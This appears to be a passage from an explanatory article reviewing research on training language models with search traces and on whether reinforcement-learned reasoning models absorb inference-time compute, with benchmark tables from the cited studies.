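Countdown is a small, artificial problem, and later researchers tried training on search traces for harder ones. In *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024) trained a 2.7-billion-parameter model on the text of board games, then fine-tuned it on written-out chess searches. These traces include numerical evaluations derived from the chess engine Stockfish, whereas Stream of Search left scores implicit. The prompt sets how many moves the model should consider and how far ahead it should look.

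The model followed these instructions well, producing a tree of the right shape in 99.6% of about 6,000 positions. It played better as the team allowed it larger trees, up to four moves wide and two deep. In one position, its initial evaluation ranked another move highest, but looking one step further led it to the only winning move. (The gain of about 300 Elo points that the paper highlights comes from a separate experiment, in which a program ran MCTS outside the model.)

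In *ASTRO*, Kim, Goyal and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to mathematics written in ordinary language. They ran MCTS with Llama-3.3-70B, sampling eight steps at a time and finishing the solution 16 times from each to estimate its value. From each tree they chose one good solution and up to two branches that ended in different wrong answers. They joined these into a path that follows a wrong branch to its end, returns to the point where it split from the good solution, and continues from there. The language model then rewrote the path as a worked solution, adding stock phrases of doubt before each return.

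An ASTRO trace therefore leaves out most of the search tree, and the only mistakes it keeps are those that lead to a correction. This makes it much shorter than a Stream of Search trace, and it always ends in success.

The team fine-tuned the older Llama-3.1-70B on 36,100 of these solutions and then applied reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. As a control, they repeated both stages with the same number of direct solutions from the same search trees.

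| Model | MATH-500 | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 65.8% | 37.5% | 10.0% |
| Fine-tuned on direct solutions | 65.8% | 45.2% | 16.7% |
| Fine-tuned on backtracking | 69.6% | 51.9% | 13.3% |
| Direct solutions, then reinforcement learning | 79.8% | 60.5% | 27.1% |
| Backtracking, then reinforcement learning | 81.8% | 64.4% | 30.0% |

(Another table in the paper gives 16.3% for the fine-tuned backtracking model on AIME.) The full method raised the MATH-500 score by 16 points, but 14 of those points came without any backtracking in the training data. Backtracking added 2.0 to 3.9 points across the three tests, which is a consistent advantage, though the two points on MATH-500 amount to only ten problems.

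ASTRO also found that, over the course of training, the model's scores and the number of times it backtracked had correlations above 0.8. Both increased during training, so the correlation doesn't show that backtracking caused the improvement. The comparison with direct solutions is better evidence, and it suggests a much smaller effect.

### From board games to mathematics

Molfetta and colleagues tested whether search in one field can improve reasoning in another. They trained game-playing programs through self-play on four small board games, including Connect Four and a simplified Othello. For each position, they turned part of the program's MCTS into a short explanation with the preferred move, usually one alternative, and sometimes the opponent's reply. They used code to replay every line and check that it was legal.

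They got the best results by using these explanations indirectly. The student model was given only the position and wrote its own answer. A frozen copy of the model, given both the position and the explanation, computed next-token probabilities at each point in that answer. Training moved the student's probabilities toward the copy's. For Qwen3-4B-Base, this raised the average score on six mathematics benchmarks from 24.1 to 36.6, even though the training data contained no mathematics problems. Fine-tuning directly on the explanations raised the average to 30.3.

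The control in this experiment used the same training method but took its moves and brief explanations from a simple rule-based player that did no search. It reached 33.9, so search accounted for 2.7 points of the 12.5-point gain.

| Model | Before training | Rule-based player | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 24.1 | 33.9 | 36.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off | 48.3 | 51.0 | 51.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking on | 74.9 | 74.9 | 75.0 |
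| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.5 | 19.3 | 19.2 |

Search added almost nothing on the other models. The only model with a large gain was also the only one without earlier instruction training, so it may mainly have learned to work through a problem and give its answer in the required format. Search had a clearer effect on games outside the training set, where Qwen3-4B-Base won 45% of the time, compared with 35% for the control and 15% before training.

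### Does the trace have to make sense?

These controls compare search traces with clean solutions or simpler explanations. *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) used a harsher control, in which the traces belong to a different problem. The models had to find a path through a 30 × 30 maze. Their training traces came from A-star, a standard search algorithm that explores the most promising squares first. The traces followed a format that Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) had developed for training models on such searches. The format is exact, so a program could check every step that a model wrote.

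The team trained models of about 380 million parameters from scratch on 500,000 mazes. One group of models trained on each maze with its own search trace and correct path. For another group, the team shuffled the traces, so each maze came with its own correct path but the search trace of an unrelated maze.

| Training mazes | Test mazes | Correct traces | Shuffled traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without loops | Same kind | 79.9% | 83.3% |
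| Without loops | Cave-like | 0.0% | 11.7% |
| Randomly placed walls | Same kind | 56.2% | 89.1% |
| Randomly placed walls | Cave-like | 62.1% | 95.4% |

The shuffled traces worked at least as well in all four cases. A model trained only on the paths, with no traces, did far worse, solving 10.0% of the loop-free mazes. After reinforcement learning, the models trained on shuffled traces were ahead of those trained on unshuffled ones, at 99.5% against 89.6% on loop-free mazes. On mazes with randomly placed walls, reinforcement learning improved the answers of the model trained on unshuffled traces but made its searches less accurate. The share of its correct paths that followed a valid trace fell from 81% to 43%.

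In a smaller test, mixing some shuffled traces with correct ones lowered accuracy, but accuracy recovered as the share of shuffled traces approached 100%. Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that the traces' consistency matters more than their meaning. Another possible explanation is that writing a long, predictable text gives the model more computation before it has to output a path. The two explanations are compatible, and neither requires the model to run the search that its text describes.

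Even models with correct traces hadn't fully learned the algorithm. One model's accuracy fell from 67.8% to 35.0% on mazes that needed somewhat longer searches than those in training, and to 16.2% on mazes that needed still longer ones, though a program that runs A-star would solve them all.

The objection applies less to Stream of Search. A Countdown trace succeeds only if it contains the solution, and a search over another problem's numbers can't contain it. In the maze experiments, the model writes its path separately after the trace, so it can ignore the trace's content. ASTRO's solutions fall in between. The final answer normally follows from the last branch, but the earlier mistakes could help just by making the text longer. Giving each problem the mistakes from another one would test whether their content matters, as the shuffled mazes did.

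## Do reasoning models absorb the compute spent at inference?

A reasoning model is a language model trained, mostly through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, to write a long chain of thought before it answers. OpenAI announced the first prominent one, o1, in September 2024. DeepSeek-R1 followed a few months later, and its engineers had trouble getting MCTS to work. These models use far more inference-time compute than their predecessors, and researchers disagree about whether training turns any of that compute into lasting ability.

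Part of the disagreement comes from confusing three claims. The first is that the model has learned to search inside its chain of thought, as the Stream of Search model did on Countdown. This makes the model more capable but saves no compute. The second is that training makes one attempt as good as many attempts were before training. The third, and most ambitious, is that one generation's compute-intensive reasoning can train a successor that needs less reasoning.

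If a model solves a problem in 10% of its attempts and a perfect checker picks out any correct answer, sixteen independent attempts will succeed with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or about 81%. The goal of distillation is to raise the success rate of a single attempt towards that figure.

How much repeated attempts help depends heavily on having a checker. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute let models submit repeated answers to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. Further submissions added 25.2 percentage points when the models were told whether each answer was right, but only 9.3 when they weren't. Even the smaller gain is overstated for someone who can't tell which answer is right, because a question counted as solved if any submission was correct. Developers have checkers for their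 training problems, but users often have none, so users benefit more from a better first attempt than from the chance to make sixteen.

### Learning to search in the chain of thought

The best evidence that reinforcement learning teaches this kind of search comes from Countdown. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) trained two models of about 3 billion parameters, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, identically in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*. Both started with low scores, but Qwen reached about 60% and Llama about 30%.

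The team used another language model to count how often Qwen and Llama checked their results, backtracked, set subgoals or worked backwards from the target. Before reinforcement learning, Qwen did all four more often than Llama. Qwen then checked and backtracked more as its accuracy rose, while Llama did little of either throughout.

To test whether the behaviors caused the improvement, the team first fine-tuned Llama on Countdown solutions in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet used them. After the same reinforcement learning, Llama matched or exceeded Qwen. It did equally well when every solution in the fine-tuning data was wrong, so it was not simply copying correct answers.

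In two control runs on Countdown, the fine-tuning data had either an empty chain of thought or one filled with placeholder tokens to the same length. Llama stayed at around 30 to 35%. The maze experiments with shuffled traces left open the possibility that extra text helps just by giving the model more computation, but extra text wasn't enough on Countdown.

Reinforcement learning therefore seems to strengthen search that a model can already do a little of, and it can't reinforce backtracking in a model that never backtracks. This result may not extend to many other tasks, since Countdown rewards trial and error more than most do. In the fine-tuned Llama, reinforcement learning strengthened checking and backtracking but weakened the other two behaviors. Late in training, Qwen stopped commenting on its failures and just tried one combination after another, so counting phrases of doubt can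 miss some of the search.

### One attempt against many

Researchers compare single and repeated attempts using pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If training has absorbed the benefit of repeated attempts, the trained model's pass@1 should approach the original model's pass@k.

Reasoning models absorb only part of the benefit of compute spent at inference. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on competition mathematics with six reinforcement learning algorithms. In one run, single-attempt accuracy (pass@1) on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%. With all six algorithms, however, the trained models' single-attempt accuracy on new problems of the same kind was about 43 points below the original model's score with 256 attempts.

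Yue and colleagues also found that base models overtake their trained versions when both get enough attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts. They found the same pattern in code and visual reasoning.

Training can raise a model's average success rate in one attempt while lowering it over many attempts. Suppose a model solves problems A and B 10% of the time each, and training changes this to 80% for A and 0% for B. Average success in one attempt rises from 10% to 40%. The average chance of solving a problem at least once in 16 attempts falls from 81% to 50%, because the model now always fails on B.

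With hundreds of attempts, a model can also guess a numerical answer without solving the problem. Yue and colleagues checked for this by hand on the hardest grade-school problems that the base model had answered. They found at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 problems, so lucky guesses don't explain much of the result there. They conclude that reinforcement learning makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, without adding new ones.

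*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) disputes the second half of that conclusion. When a model succeeds in one attempt with probability *p*, a small increase in *p* raises pass@k at a rate of k(1 − p)^(k−1), which is almost zero for large *k* unless *p* is tiny. Training typically samples eight attempts per problem. One success in eight suggests that *p* is about 1/8, which makes at least one success in 256 attempts almost certain. More training on that problem can't noticeably raise its pass@256, but it still makes the model's answers less varied, which can lower pass@256 on other problems. A fall in average pass@256 could therefore hide real gains.

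Chen and colleagues looked for such gains in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Some problems that the original model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable early in training, while a larger number of others dropped out of reach. When the team updated the model only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the original model's on difficult benchmarks. (Their method penalizes wrong attempts, so it can learn from a group in which all eight fail.)

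Some of the problems may appear newly solvable only by chance. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row, so 256 failures don't show that it can't solve the problem. The experiment with restricted updates is stronger evidence because it changed the training and measured the effect. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues that reinforcement learning with a curriculum of training problems can give a model abilities its base model lacks.

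Despite their different conclusions, the two sides agree that single attempts improve and that, after standard training, the model can no longer solve some problems it could previously solve with repeated attempts. Chen and colleagues also found that most of the improvement comes early. Between the fifth and twentieth passes through the training data, average pass@1 on two benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

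Yue and colleagues got a different result when they tested distillation from a stronger model. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning did better than its base model, whether the models had few attempts or many. A model can therefore gain new abilities by training on another model's written reasoning. But the teacher was much stronger than the student, so this doesn't show that a model can gain as much from its own reasoning.

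### Answering without the written reasoning

A more demanding form of distillation removes the chain of thought. Yu, Xu and colleagues at Meta tried this in *Distilling System 2 into System 1* (2024), before reasoning models became common. They ran a slow method that generates intermediate text, filtered its answers, and trained the model to give the remaining answers directly.

Distillation worked for some methods. In Rephrase and Respond, for example, a model rewrites the question before answering it, and the distilled model could skip the rewriting. The technology news site The Decoder reported that distillation failed for chain-of-thought reasoning in mathematics. This is likely because a model does a fixed amount of computation for each token. Rewording a question may fit within that limit, but the model may need to write down intermediate results for a calculation with many dependent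 steps.

Distillation was easier for AlphaZero in this respect, because a move is a single output and the network didn't have to write out a proof that the move was good. For mathematics, a more realistic aim is to keep the useful steps and cut the wasted ones, which Yu and colleagues' failure doesn't rule out.

The size of the student also limits what it can learn. Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) found in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* that models with up to 3 billion parameters don't consistently benefit from training on long chains of thought, so a developer can't assume that a very small model will learn from whatever a large one writes.

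### Training a successor on expensive reasoning

The argument that later reasoning models could solve the same problems with less compute gained attention in January 2025, soon after OpenAI announced o3. Suppose a reasoning model uses 50,000 tokens to solve a hard problem, mostly on dead ends. The developer can check the answer, remove the dead ends, and train the next model on the short solution. That model makes better first guesses, so its long searches can solve harder problems, and those solutions become training data for the model after it.

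AlphaZero is the precedent for this loop. The loop's supporters argue that more search with a fixed model soon brings diminishing returns, so compute-heavy search is best used to improve the model that guides it. On this view, a reasoning model that is expensive to run is valuable mainly as a source of training data, and most users will eventually get a cheaper model trained on that data.

In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, Toby Ord (2025) makes a related distinction between inference during deployment and during training. A company pays for deployment inference every time someone asks a question. It pays for training inference once and can spread the cost over all later use. The same 50,000 tokens could serve either purpose, so a rise in inference compute doesn't by itself show that AI will stay expensive to use.

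One objection is that the loop may not extend far beyond the problems it uses. AlphaZero could generate as many scored games as it needed, but language models need problems with checkable answers, and useful ones may run out. Critics replied in 2025 that nobody had shown the method to work at the scale of pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict trillions of tokens of text. If so, reasoning could bring one large improvement without starting a lasting cycle of them.

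Llama improved on Countdown only after it had seen examples of backtracking, so a successor trained only on solutions with the dead ends removed might make better first guesses but recover less well from bad ones. Developers could train on solutions both with and without dead ends, or restore the ability to recover with more reinforcement learning.

Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, estimated that the cost of reaching a given score on a collection of benchmarks was falling by a median factor of 73 a year, though the estimate varied widely with the method. Cheaper inference lowers the cost of generating solutions and training on them, but Ruiloba Portilla notes that public data can't show whether AI companies are running such a loop.

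### How much of the gain comes from longer reasoning

In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (October 2025), Ord tried to measure how much of a reasoning model's advantage requires extra compute on every use. He compared Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 with an earlier version of Sonnet that he assumed to be its base model.

Ord plotted Sonnet 3.7's scores against the number of tokens it wrote and drew a trend line. He then measured how far the earlier model fell below the line at its own answer length. That gap is the improvement from training when the answers are equally long, and he attributed the rest of the gain to longer reasoning.

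| Benchmark | Gain at equal length | Further gain from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

On the MATH problems, the longest chains of thought were about 30 times as long as the earlier model's answers. The larger gains therefore came with much more inference compute per question.

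Training was responsible for more than 8 to 37% of the improvement, because the gain from longer reasoning depended on training too. Ord says that reinforcement learning taught the model to use long chains of thought productively. He measured the part of the gain that users must keep paying for. His result supports the claim that models learned to search in text, and it suggests that they had absorbed much less at equal length.

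Comparing one reasoning model with its presumed base at one point in time provides little evidence about successors. The reasoning model's long answers could still become training data for a later model. Ord considers comparing model generations more important, but notes that outsiders can't do it cleanly. Public models also differ in their data, size and other training, and any of these differences could be mistaken for a benefit of reinforcement learning.

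Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues that models now use more compute partly because they take on bigger tasks. If a two-hour programming task takes twice as many tokens as a one-hour task, the cost relative to a human programmer's wages hasn't changed. The piece illustrates this with invented data, so it doesn't show how much of the increase in token use comes from bigger tasks. But because token use also depends on task size, the total is a poor measure of absorption.

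Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies to Ord by looking at the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens in April 2025 to score roughly 27%. GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December. Token use fell almost ninefold, but the cost fell only about threefold because each token was more expensive. A larger model that does more computation per token may therefore have replaced some of the written reasoning.

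### Successive generations at the same token budget

A fair comparison of model generations has to give each the same amount of compute at inference. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) points out that OpenAI's published results on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, don't compare o1 and o3 this way. Even o3's lower-compute setting used more than ten times as much compute as o1's lowest.

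McFadyen and colleagues ran a better comparison, testing three generations of models each from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, with the same tools and token limits. For cybersecurity, they used existing results from a similar set of models. They asked whether newer models solved more tasks, solved them more reliably, or needed fewer tokens.

Newer models solved more tasks on all six benchmarks in this analysis and solved them more reliably on five. They used significantly fewer output tokens on four: cybersecurity challenges, two tests of software work, and medical questions. These savings remained among tasks that every model could solve, so they don't come from differences in which tasks the models solved.

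McFadyen and colleagues found no clear saving on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam. Their result isn't directly comparable with Epoch AI's ninefold reduction on FrontierMath, which seems to contradict it. Epoch AI compared a small model using a lot of reasoning with a later, more expensive one using little, while McFadyen and colleagues kept the reasoning settings fixed and used only 12 FrontierMath problems.

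Successor models therefore need less reasoning on some tasks, but this could happen without distillation. Ruiloba Portilla compared models grouped by training compute. To reach 70% on GPQA Diamond, one group needed about 1.6 million tokens, while a group with ten times the training compute needed about 111,000. The extra training compute alone might have produced this saving.

Models also seem to be getting better at reasoning without writing out the steps. Epoch AI notes that this ability appears to be growing exponentially and that reinforcement learning itself doesn't seem to be the cause. Developers may have added solutions from earlier reasoning models to the pretraining data, but larger models, better human-written text or more training compute could explain the trend equally well. To isolate the effect of distillation, a developer would have to train two otherwise identical models,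 with and without the earlier models' solutions, and compare them at the same token budget.

Models also still benefit from thinking for longer, despite the savings on familiar tasks. In McFadyen and colleagues' tests on FrontierMath, raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved scores by about 12 points on average, though the gain varied widely between models. The two oldest models stopped improving earliest, while most later ones kept improving at larger budgets.
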